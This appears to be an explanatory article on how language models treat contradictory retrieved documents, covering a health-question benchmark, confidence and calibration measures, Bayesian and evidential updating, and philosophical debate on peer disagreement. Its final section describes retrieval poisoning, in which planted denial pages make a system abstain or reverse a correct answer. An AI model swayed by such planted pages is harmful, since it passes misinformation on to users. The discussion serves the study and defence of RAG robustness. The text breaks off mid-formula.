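# Uncertainty and robustness when language models read contradictory evidence

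## Contradictory sources and the measures of confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions using documents that a search program fetches. Those documents can contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Researchers study what a model answers in such cases and whether its confidence still predicts whether the answer is right.

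*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 81 health questions and 920 pairs of web pages, where the two pages in each pair take opposite sides. One of the questions is "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", and *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) quotes one of the pairs for it. According to one page, for readers with poor cholesterol numbers, "working out should be a key part of your get-healthy strategy", because the right workouts "can raise levels of heart-protecting HDL cholesterol and drop dangerous triglyceride levels". According to the other, "Exercise itself doesn't directly lower cholesterol", although it does strengthen the heart and circulation.

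The benchmark's answer is yes, so the first page counts as the correct document and the second as the incorrect one. The questions and the judgments of the pages come from the TREC Health Misinformation track, a series of search-engine evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied the assessors. The pages are ordinary consumer websites and average 2,347 words.

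Medical research supports the "yes", with qualifications. *The Effect of Exercise Training on Blood Lipids* (Smart, Downes and colleagues, 2024) pooled 148 randomised trials with 8,673 participants. On average, exercise lowered total cholesterol by 5.90 mg/dL, LDL (the "bad" cholesterol) by 7.22 mg/dL and triglycerides, another blood fat, by 8.01 mg/dL, and it raised HDL by 2.11 mg/dL. These changes are modest, and the review reported no benefit for total cholesterol in 37.1% of studies. The passage from the "correct" page is right about HDL and triglycerides but does not mention LDL or total cholesterol.

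A chatbot would come across these two pages through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with documents fetched for the question. A retrieval program ranks documents from a collection or the web by how well they match the user's question, and the system puts the top few into the model's input along with the question. These retrieved documents are the context. Without them, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state unaided. Training fixes that knowledge at a certain date, and retrieval can supply newer or more specialised information without retraining the model.

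The two sources of knowledge can disagree. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of conflict. A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between the documents and the model's parametric knowledge. If a model answers "yes" to the cholesterol question without documents, the second page conflicts with its memory; if it answers "no", the first page does. Whether a document conflicts with memory therefore depends on the model, and Xu and colleagues advise researchers to choose test questions that match what the model under test knows. An inter-document conflict is a disagreement between retrieved documents, such as the two cholesterol pages, which conflict whatever the model has learned. It falls under what Xu and colleagues call inter-context conflict, a wider category that also includes the user's prompts and the earlier conversation.

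Xu and colleagues add intra-memory conflict, where a model gives different answers to different wordings of the same question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same classification. Most research has focused on context-memory conflict, but recent works such as *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) study disagreement within the context.

Zhang and colleagues separate these situations by asking each question under five conditions: no document, only the correct page, only the incorrect page, both pages with the correct one first, and both pages with the incorrect one first. Han and colleagues use the same conditions to study confidence.

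### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence is a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers get it from the probabilities the model computes, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a confidence rating the model generates.

Token probability is the most direct of these. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Han and colleagues look only at the scores for YES and NO. If *a* is the score for YES and *b* the score for NO, then

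p(YES) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

and p(NO) is the remainder. The confidence is whichever of the two is larger. With scores of 2.0 for YES and 0.5 for NO, p(YES) is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82, so the model answers YES with confidence 0.82. This is cheap, since it takes a single run of the model. It also leaves no room for "a little, on average", which is arguably the best short answer to the cholesterol question.

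Confidence measures for longer answers usually start with the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) explain in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* that this product penalises long answers. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a two-token answer scores 0.81. Length normalisation raises the product to the power 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, so both answers score 0.9.

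Even a length-normalised measure can underestimate a model's confidence, because the model divides its probability among different phrasings of the same answer. "Yes, it can" and "Exercise does lower cholesterol", for example, are different strings with the same meaning.

Agreement among samples gets round this. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and compares the answers. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy is a more careful version, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed from ten samples per question. A second program groups the samples by meaning: two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The score is then the entropy over the groups,

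SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of group C and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version adds up the model's sequence probabilities within each group. Where the model's owner does not reveal probabilities, a discrete version uses the fraction of samples in the group.

Suppose that, of ten sampled answers to the cholesterol question, six mean "yes", three mean "no" and one means "only triglycerides". The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. Higher values mean more uncertainty, from 0 if all ten samples share one meaning to 2.30 if all ten differ. Semantic entropy can rank answers from safest to riskiest, but because its scale does not run from 0 to 1, a researcher must convert it, using questions with known answers, before reading it as a probability.

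The program can group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so reported uncertainty about a date on which the samples agreed. A more basic limit is that the method detects only answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of 0.

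Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer when asked, for example "80%". It requires only the model's text, so it works with any chatbot, including those whose owners reveal no probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how far such statements can be trusted. Models tend to state high, round numbers, and the numbers shift with the wording of the request. However, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can make its token probabilities less reliable, and for some assistants the stated number matches accuracy better than the token probability does. In P(True), a method that falls between the two, the model reads the question together with a proposed answer, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "True" as the next token.

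These measures can disagree. A model might assign a probability of 0.99 to the token YES, answer "yes" in seven out of ten samples when it can write full sentences, and state "80%" when asked how confident it is. A claim that a model was "90% confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced the number.

### Checking confidence against ten answers

Confidence from any measure has to be compared with results. The table lists ten invented answers to yes/no questions, each given with one correct and one incorrect document in the context. The last column shows what happened when the same model received the same two documents in the opposite order.

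| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error | Result with documents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.0004 | right |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0.0016 | right |
| 3 | 0.94 | wrong | 0.8836 | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0.0064 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.78 | right | 0.0484 | right |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 | right |
| 7 | 0.72 | wrong | 0.5184 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.58 | right | 0.1764 | right |
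| 9 | 0.55 | right | 0.2025 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 0.2704 | wrong |

Seven of the ten answers are right in the original order, and the average confidence is 0.77.

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are correct. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 0.80, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

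ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With a bin width of 0.1, the ten answers fall into three bins. Answers 1 to 4 have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.20. For answers 5 to 7, the figures are 0.75 and 0.67, a gap of 0.08. For answers 8 to 10, they are 0.55 and 0.67, so the model is underconfident by 0.12. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.14.

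That figure depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one bin, the ECE drops to 0.07, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.77 and the accuracy of 0.70, because underconfidence at low confidence levels cancels some of the overconfidence at higher ones. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which of two methods scores better.

They also point out that good calibration does not make confidence useful. If the model had reported 0.70 for every answer in the table, its ECE would be 0, but a reader would not know which three answers to distrust. Similarly, the correct answer in HealthContradict is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" with confidence 0.735 would be perfectly calibrated without reading any of the text. Its accuracy would also be 73.5%, so a model that scores lower on this benchmark does worse than always answering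 "no".

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 2.17, so the score is 0.217. Answer 3, which was wrong but given a confidence of 0.94, accounts for two fifths of the total. The score depends both on calibration and on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but it does not show which of the two a model has failed at. Reporting 0.70 for every answer would have scored 0.210, slightly better than the model's varied confidence.

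AUROC looks only at the separation. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. By confidence, answers 1 and 2 rank above all three wrong answers, answers 4, 5 and 6 rank above two each, and answers 8 and 9 rank above only answer 10. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 14 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

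Selective prediction puts the ranking to work. The system answers only the highest-scoring share of questions, called the coverage, and abstains on the rest:

selective accuracy = right answers among those given / answers given

At 50% coverage the model gives answers 1 to 5, four of which are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. At 30% coverage it gives only the top three, and accuracy falls to 67% because the confident mistake is now one of three answers instead of one of five. Abstaining more often raises accuracy only if the mistakes are near the bottom of the ranking.

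All of these figures come from one ordering of the documents. The flip rate comes from two:

flip rate = questions whose answer changes when the documents are reordered / all questions

Answers 3, 4 and 9 change, so the flip rate is 30%. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 60%, because one of the three changes corrects a mistake. On the cholesterol question, Han and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched from YES to NO when they put the incorrect page first.

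The flip rate measures part of what researchers mean by robustness. A robust model keeps the right answer when misleading or irrelevant text is added, and gives the same answer when the same text is rearranged. For misleading text, Zhang and colleagues take the questions that a model answers correctly without documents and report the share it gets wrong after reading the incorrect page.

### Following from the documents and being true

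The word "right" in the table is ambiguous. A person who asks a chatbot to answer from a set of documents may want to know whether the answer follows from those documents, or whether it is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish these two properties, since a claim can have either one without the other. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, and factually true if established knowledge supports it.

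Suppose the model receives only the second cholesterol page and answers "no". That answer follows from the page, and a model would be right to be 95% confident that it does. But the answer is false according to the trials that Smart and colleagues pooled. In this condition, the benchmark instructs the model to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that follows the instruction exactly answers "no" and is marked wrong. If its token probability for NO was high, the calibration metrics count the answer as a confident error, even though the same probability would have been appropriate as a measure of confidence in what the page implies.

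The reverse can happen with the first page. Suppose the model reads only the passage quoted above and answers that exercise lowers LDL and total cholesterol. This is true on average, and a model with good parametric knowledge could reasonably be confident of it. But strictly, the claim does not follow from the passage, which is about HDL and triglycerides. Triglycerides are not cholesterol, and a rise in HDL alone would raise total cholesterol. The assessors nevertheless took the page as a whole to support a "yes".

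Fadeeva and colleagues connect the two kinds of confidence with a formula:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, if unfaithful)

As an invented example, suppose the answer "no" with the second page has a 0.95 probability of following from the page. Suppose also that claims that follow from pages of this sort are true 30% of the time, and claims the model makes on its own are true 60% of the time. Then P(true) is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.32. The model should be almost certain that it has reported the page correctly, but should still consider its answer more likely false than true. Most of the gap between 0.95 and 0.32 comes from the 30% figure, which measures the reliability of the source rather than the model.

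To estimate the parts of the formula for longer answers, Fadeeva and colleagues use a separate program, AlignScore, to judge how far the documents support each claim. For the faithful case, they use the model's token probabilities with the documents in place. For the unfaithful case, they remove the documents and recompute the probabilities of the same words, so that only parametric knowledge counts.

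With both cholesterol pages in the context, it is no longer clear what a faithful answer would be. One page supports "yes" and the other "no", and neither answer follows from the two together in any useful sense. An answer could be faithful to both by reporting that the pages disagree, but a yes/no format doesn't allow that. Soudani and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal account of how confidence should respond to documents by assuming that the context is factually correct and does not contradict itself. Then whatever follows from the documents is also true, and one number can measure confidence in both an answer's faithfulness and its truth. Every mixed pair in HealthContradict violates both assumptions.

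Researchers disagree about how a model's confidence should change when it reads a document that contradicts its answer. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to the cholesterol question with confidence 0.90 when it has no documents, and then receives the second page. On one view, its confidence should fall even if its answer stays the same, because someone has published a contrary claim and the model cannot rule out that the claim is correct. Soudani and colleagues require uncertainty to rise when a context they assume to be correct contradicts the answer and the answer stays the same. On the other view, the contradiction is a disturbance that a good answer should survive. Zhang and colleagues treat "resisting incorrect context" as a strength in a medical model, since people who ask health questions often cannot tell a bad page from a good one. Han and colleagues call conflict "both an uncertainty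 and robustness problem", and a model can meet both demands by keeping its "yes" and lowering its confidence. The two views conflict when the model still answers "yes" at 0.90 after reading the page, since it has ignored evidence on the first view but passed the test on the second.

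## The case for treating contradiction as uncertainty

The model answers "yes" to the cholesterol question with confidence 0.90, reads a page that supports "no", and still answers "yes" with confidence 0.90. If the page is new information, this is consistent with probability theory only if the page is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. If the page is more reliable than that, the model's confidence should fall, even if "yes" remains the better answer. The size of the drop depends on the page's reliability and takes only a short calculation for a yes/no question.

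### Updating on two documents

Let a document's reliability be the probability that it gives the correct answer, whichever answer that is. Suppose one document, with reliability r1, supports "yes" and another, with reliability r2, supports "no". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Each document multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the document would support the answer it does if the truth is "yes", divided by the same probability if the truth is "no".

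If the truth is "yes", the document for "yes" is right, which has probability r1. If the truth is "no", that document is wrong, which has probability 1 − r1. Its ratio is therefore r1/(1 − r1). The document for "no" is wrong if the truth is "yes" and right if the truth is "no", so its ratio is (1 − r2)/r2. Provided the documents make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × r1/(1 − r1) × (1 − r2)/r2

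Suppose "yes" starts at even odds, and the document supporting it has reliability 0.9. Alone, that document raises the odds to 9 to 1, a confidence of 0.90. A contrary document with reliability 0.6 multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which lowers them to 6 to 1, a confidence of 0.86. The table shows the result for other contrary documents.

| Reliability of the document for "no" | Confidence in "yes" |
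|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 |

When both documents have reliability 0.9, their ratios cancel and the reader's confidence returns to the prior. The answer changes only in the last row. The formula also covers a context-memory conflict, with the model's confidence before reading as the prior. For example, a confidence of 0.90 from memory and a contrary page with reliability 0.6 again give 0.86.

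*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) points out that the word "reliability" needs to be used carefully. It can mean the chance that a witness reports the truth, as it does here, or the chance that a report is true once the witness has made it. The two differ when one answer is more common. In HealthContradict, where "no" is correct for 73.5% of items, a page that gives the correct answer 80% of the time would be right only 59% of the time when it supports "yes".

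Because multiplication gives the same product in any order, the order of the documents drops out. Averaging, a common shortcut, lacks this property. A reader who starts at 0.50 and averages first with 0.90 and then with 0.40 (the probability of "yes" given only a page for "no" with reliability 0.6) ends at 0.55. With the pages reversed, the reader ends at 0.68. Easwaran and colleagues therefore recommend a multiplicative rule for people who learn each other's probabilities, p and q:

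new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

With 0.90 and 0.40, this again gives 0.86. So if a model's confidence changes when the same two pages swap places, the model is not making this update, however reliable or unreliable the pages are.

The rule can also raise confidence. If the 0.6 document supported "yes" as well, the odds would be 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93, which is higher than either document justifies alone. An average could never exceed 0.90. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and argue that it is reasonable because each source adds evidence that the other lacks. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) reaches a similar result for opinions about objective chances and presents the multiplicative rule as a way to add another person's evidence to one's own without hearing what it is.

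The rule fails when sources share their evidence. Suppose two pages with reliability 0.8 both support "yes" because they copied the same press release. Multiplying their ratios gives odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94, but there is only one piece of evidence, so the correct figure is 0.80. Copying can also hide a conflict. Two copies for "yes" and one independent page for "no", all with reliability 0.7, look like a majority and give 0.70, although the evidence is evenly split. If two pages disagree because one misreported a trial that both cite, a reader who started from even odds should never be more confident than the trial warrants.

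The same difficulty arises with what a model learned in training. If the training data included the contrary page, or a hundred like it, the model's confidence of 0.90 may already reflect that evidence, and lowering the figure again would count the page twice. This is an exception to the requirement that confidence must fall, but a researcher who cannot inspect the training data cannot easily tell when it applies.

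### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

If the odds start out even, a reader who sees two equally reliable pages on opposite sides ends up at a probability of 0.50, the same as a reader who has seen no pages. The reader with no evidence should look for some, but one who already has strong evidence on both sides needs to hear about both or find out why they disagree.

The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated the difference with two urns in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The other holds them in unknown proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but it has more of what Keynes called "weight" for the first urn because it rests on more relevant evidence. He wrote, metaphorically, that probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable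 evidence, while weight measures their sum. A contradicting page therefore lowers the probability of "yes" and increases the weight.

Keynes was unsure how useful the idea was in practice, and later writers have disputed his claim that relevant evidence always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal how limited the old evidence was. For example, someone who has read one page on cholesterol and then finds a contrary page citing a dozen unfamiliar trials learns how limited the first page was as evidence.

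Work on language models often does not distinguish inadequate evidence from conflicting evidence. For instance, *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "inadequate or conflicting training data" as a single cause of uncertainty. A single confidence score cannot distinguish the two either, so a system needs at least one more number to treat them differently.

Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability from the 1960s and 1970s, supplies one. It divides a total of 1, called mass, among sets of answers as well as single answers. Mass on "yes" stands for evidence that specifically supports "yes", and mass on the whole set {yes, no} stands for ignorance. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, apply this to retrieved documents. In their system, a small language model reads each document and gives every candidate answer an evidence score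 of 0 or more. The scores define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities: for a yes/no question, it describes how plausible each possible value of P(yes) is. Its parameters are the evidence scores plus 1:

α = evidence + 1

expected probability of an answer = its α / sum of all α

vacuity = number of answers / sum of all α

With no evidence, α is (1, 1), the expected probability of "yes" is 1/2, and the vacuity, or share of ignorance, is 1. With a score of 8 on each side, α is (9, 9). The expected probability is still 1/2, but the vacuity is 2/18, or 0.11. Adding 8 points for "yes" would raise the expected probability to 0.90 in the first case, but only to 17/26, or 0.65, in the second.

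Hossain and colleagues do not simply add up the scores of all documents. They turn each document's scores into masses and combine the documents one at a time. Take a page with a score of 8 for "yes" and none for "no". It puts mass 0.8 on "yes" and 0.2 on ignorance, and a page on the other side does the same for "no". The conflict between them, K, is the product of the masses on incompatible answers, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's original rule discards K and rescales what remains, which leaves an ignorance of 0.11, lower than for either page alone. Hossain and colleagues instead move a share λ of the conflict into ignorance:

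ignorance after combining = (product of the two ignorance masses) + λK

With λ set to 0.6, the final ignorance is 0.04 + 0.384, or about 0.42. The remaining 0.58 is split equally between "yes" and "no". The system answers directly if the final ignorance is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is higher. For the two contradictory pages, it therefore explains that they disagree.

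In tests with two of Meta's Llama 3 models, the method did well when the evidence was poor. One test used factual questions from the CRAG benchmark for which the retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. The comparison systems were naive RAG, which puts the retrieved documents straight into the prompt, and Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieval and tries to repair it.

| | Naive RAG | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
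|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts acknowledged and summarised | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Abstentions | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.122 |

On ordinary CRAG questions, EvidentialRAG gave exactly the expected answer 53.8% of the time, slightly less often than Corrective RAG (54.1%). On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions without conflicts, EvidentialRAG abstained on 5.2% of questions and Corrective RAG on 12.5%, so EvidentialRAG had not become cautious about everything. Replacing its combination rule with Dempster's original rule raised the share of responses with bad claims to 45.6%, which supports the decision to keep conflict in the uncertainty score. Moving all of the conflict into ignorance (λ = 1) worked about as well as moving 60%.

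These results have two weaknesses. The system instructs its model to acknowledge conflicts, so an improvement on that measure is unsurprising. The more serious weakness is that when Hossain and colleagues raised both thresholds, so that the system answered directly more often and abstained less, the share of responses with bad claims fell to 32.1%. If caution prevented the errors, that share should have risen.

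The design also partly loses its initial distinction between conflict and ignorance, because it moves conflict into ignorance and the final score mixes the two. A single page with a score of 2.7 for "yes", accompanied by four irrelevant pages, gives an ignorance of 0.43, almost the same as the two contradictory pages. The system would then use the prompt for explaining a disagreement, even though there is none. The result also depends on document order. By the system's equations, three pages with scores of 8 give an ignorance of 0.22 and a direct "yes" in the order for, against, for, but 0.47 and an explanation of the conflict in the order for, for, against.

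### Teaching a system to abstain

Researchers had noticed before current chatbots that contradiction barely affected a model's confidence. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that read 100 Wikipedia passages at once. They took questions it answered correctly and replaced the answer with a random name, date or number of the same type in some or all of the passages that contained it. On one set of questions, changing a quarter of these passages lowered the model's confidence in the original answer for 48% of questions, and changing all of them lowered it for 52%. Chen and colleagues had expected confidence to fall as the evidence became more mixed, but found no clear connection.

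They then trained a calibrator, a separate program that decides whether to let an answer through, to abstain whenever the passages contained conflicting answers. This rule is stricter than the two-document calculation because it ignores how reliable each side is. They created conflicts in three ways: by using random substitutes, by mixing passages that answered different readings of an ambiguous question, and by mixing passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of decisions each calibrator got right.

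| Trained on | Ordinary questions | Random substitutes | Different readings | Different dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflicts (the model's own confidence) | 66.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Random substitutes | 63.6 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| Different readings | 59.8 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Different dates | 59.1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 |
| All three | 64.6 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 |

A calibrator trained on random substitutes detected them almost perfectly but was nearly useless for ambiguous questions, where it scored 13.6%. One likely reason is that random substitutes are easy to spot. In one example, the year the Buffalo Bills football team last won its division changes from 1995 to 1936, decades before the team existed. The best transfer was from different readings of ambiguous questions to different dates, even though training on readings used about a seventh as many examples as training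 on substitutes. However, the test for dates had only 55 pairs. Training on all the types together did not fix the problem, and it did worse on ambiguous questions than training on those alone.

The models are old and much weaker than today's, so we can't infer much about current systems from their scores. But the difficulty they exposed still matters for training models to be less sure when sources disagree. A model that succeeds on manufactured contradictions may not succeed on the ones users encounter.

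Lower confidence also has to change the response the reader gets. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers some evidence that it can, since Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more often when its confidence was lower. But the model became as likely to abstain as to answer only when its confidence fell to 38.6%. On a yes/no question, the favoured answer always has at least 50%. If the same threshold applied there, the model would usually answer even when the conflicting evidence was perfectly balanced, so a developer would have to set a higher threshold or have the model present both answers.

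### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have argued over the same problem in people. An epistemic peer is someone who is as likely as you are to be right about a given question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, which holds that a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as your own. In the paper's main example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a race together, and one becomes confident that Horse A won while the other becomes confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now consider both of them equally likely to be right.

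Suppose instead that one friend could reasonably stay 70% confident in her own judgment. Then the disagreement would give her some evidence that she was the better judge. After many disagreements she would be extremely confident of this, without having checked the result of a single race. Elga finds this absurd, and the same argument applies to a model whose confidence stays at 0.90 after every contrary page. Unless there is reason to think the pages worthless, that confidence implies that the model's memory is more reliable than the pages, though nobody has checked how often each is right.

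The main reply is that all the evidence should decide, including the evidence the two people disagreed about. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly imagines two people who study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis unlikely. One reads it correctly and gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2, while the other misreads it and gives 0.8. The equal weight view moves both to 0.5, as though the evidence no longer mattered once they had reacted to it. In another of Kelly's cases, two peers both overestimate the probability. Their evidence supports 0.3, but they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, and splitting the difference would make 0.8 the reasonable opinion for both.

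Defenders of equal weight reply that a competent person's approval is itself evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a logician who makes a subtle error in a proof. A capable colleague checks the proof and misses the error too. The logician's confidence then seems reasonable, even though the proof is invalid.

Kelly's objection is strongest when the reader can examine the evidence. He concedes that a third party who knows only that two equally informed people have given probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 may reasonably settle on 0.5. A model that reads two bare assertions about exercise and cholesterol is in much the same position. If one page reports the results of 148 trials, or the model can recall them, the model has evidence to assess, and giving both claims equal weight would be a mistake. Kelly still thinks it plausible that even the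 person who read the evidence correctly should move somewhat towards the other, only less far, so his view does not support unchanged confidence as a general policy.

### False balance

Critics often complain that giving weight to every contradiction produces false balance, where a fringe claim receives the same standing as an established finding. Elga considers a version of this objection called "spinelessness", which says that if informed people disagree about nearly everything, equal weight seems to require suspending judgment about nearly everything. He replies that the view requires equal weight only for people you consider equally likely to be right. In general, the probability that you are right, given a disagreement, should be whatever you would have assigned before thinking the question through. If you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and you expected to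 be right in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, then you should be 80% confident that you are right when one occurs.

The two-document calculation agrees. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions and a website on 60, with independent errors. Only the model is right on 36 questions (100 × 0.9 × 0.4), and only the website is right on 6 (100 × 0.1 × 0.6). They therefore disagree on 42 questions, and the model is right on 36 of those, or 86%, the same figure as before. Contradiction lowers confidence much less when the sources are further apart in reliability. If a large review of trials has reliability 0.99 and a consumer page that contradicts it has 0.6, confidence in the review falls only from 0.99 to 0.985. A system that reports 50% in such a case is wrong because it has misjudged the sources' reliabilities, not because it has taken contradiction too seriously.

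This defence depends entirely on how reliable each source is rated, and many systems do not rate their sources. EvidentialRAG treats all pages as equally reliable, which its designers list as a limitation. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, does the same, so it cannot distinguish a dispute among good sources from one created by a conspiracy website. As they stand, both can be accused of false balance.

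*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows how much the reliabilities matter. It tested a Bayesian update in an AI agent's memory, where newer statements can contradict older ones. When every statement had the same reliability, the update scored 67.1, below the 73.5 of a system that kept the latest statement. When the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy the sources were, the update scored 100 and keeping the latest statement scored 74.3. In another test, the system estimated reliability from how confidently each statement was worded, and it failed when false claims were worded confidently.

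Even when a model is told how reliable a source is, it may not use that information correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with four options, along with another predictor's pick and its stated accuracy. At 25% accuracy, the pick is no better than chance and should have no effect. At 0%, the model should rule that option out. Both models moved substantially towards the pick in both cases. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) found the opposite error in GPT-4o-mini, which resisted suggestions even when they were correct, while the much smaller SmolLM3-3B accepted them whether they were right or wrong. So although the calculation requires confidence to fall after a contrary page, a fall can also come from a model that gives way to any suggestion.

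## The case for treating contradiction as a robustness test

Researchers who treat contradiction as a test of robustness want a model that already gives the right answer to keep it after reading a web page that denies it, as a doctor would if a patient brought in a misleading leaflet. They reason that the page doesn't change the facts. Whether exercise lowers cholesterol, for example, does not depend on which pages a search program finds.

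Two formulas express the demand. Let A(q, D) be the model's answer to question q after reading the documents D in a given order. Let m be a piece of misleading text, and D + m the same documents with m added. A right answer should survive the addition:

A(q, D + m) = A(q, D) if A(q, D) is right

The answer should also stay the same when the same documents come in a different order, π(D):

A(q, π(D)) = A(q, D) for every order π

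A tester needs an answer key to check the first formula. The order formula can be checked without one, and even a model that is always wrong can satisfy it. People who want contradiction to lower a model's confidence must also require the model to satisfy the order formula, because the order of the documents makes no difference in the two-document calculation.

Neither formula mentions confidence, so a model that keeps its "yes" but lowers its confidence passes. The dispute is about a stricter condition, which holds the confidence C fixed as well:

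C(q, D + m) = C(q, D)

Bayes' theorem allows a model to leave its belief unchanged after reading a contradictory page only if the page was just as likely to appear whether or not its claim is true. Deliberate misinformation fits this condition fairly well.

### Publishing a denial

If a system abstains whenever its documents contradict each other, as Chen and colleagues trained their calibrator to do, anyone who dislikes an answer can suppress it. A company that wants chatbots to stop mentioning a side effect of its product only needs the search program to retrieve a page saying that the side effect does not exist. This is easier than making the system give a false answer, which would require a convincing page.

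A system that lowers its confidence a little for each contrary page is open to the same tactic, though it takes more pages. Suppose the system starts at 0.90 confidence and treats every page as independent evidence with reliability 0.6. Each denial multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, so five denials reduce them from 9:1 to about 1.2:1. A sixth reverses the answer, and one person can write all six pages.

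Models react to contradictory evidence in ways that an attacker could exploit. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, found that models declined to answer more often as the conflict between two pieces of evidence intensified. Kurfali and Östling, in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, found that models strongly favoured claims that a long document repeats. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, review security research in which planted documents made systems refuse to answer or give biased responses.

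The two-document calculation can take planted pages into account. Suppose that a share s of the pages on a topic come from people who would write "no" whatever the truth was, and that the honest pages have reliability r. For a page that supports "no", the likelihood ratio becomes

(s + (1 − s)(1 − r)) / (s + (1 − s)r)

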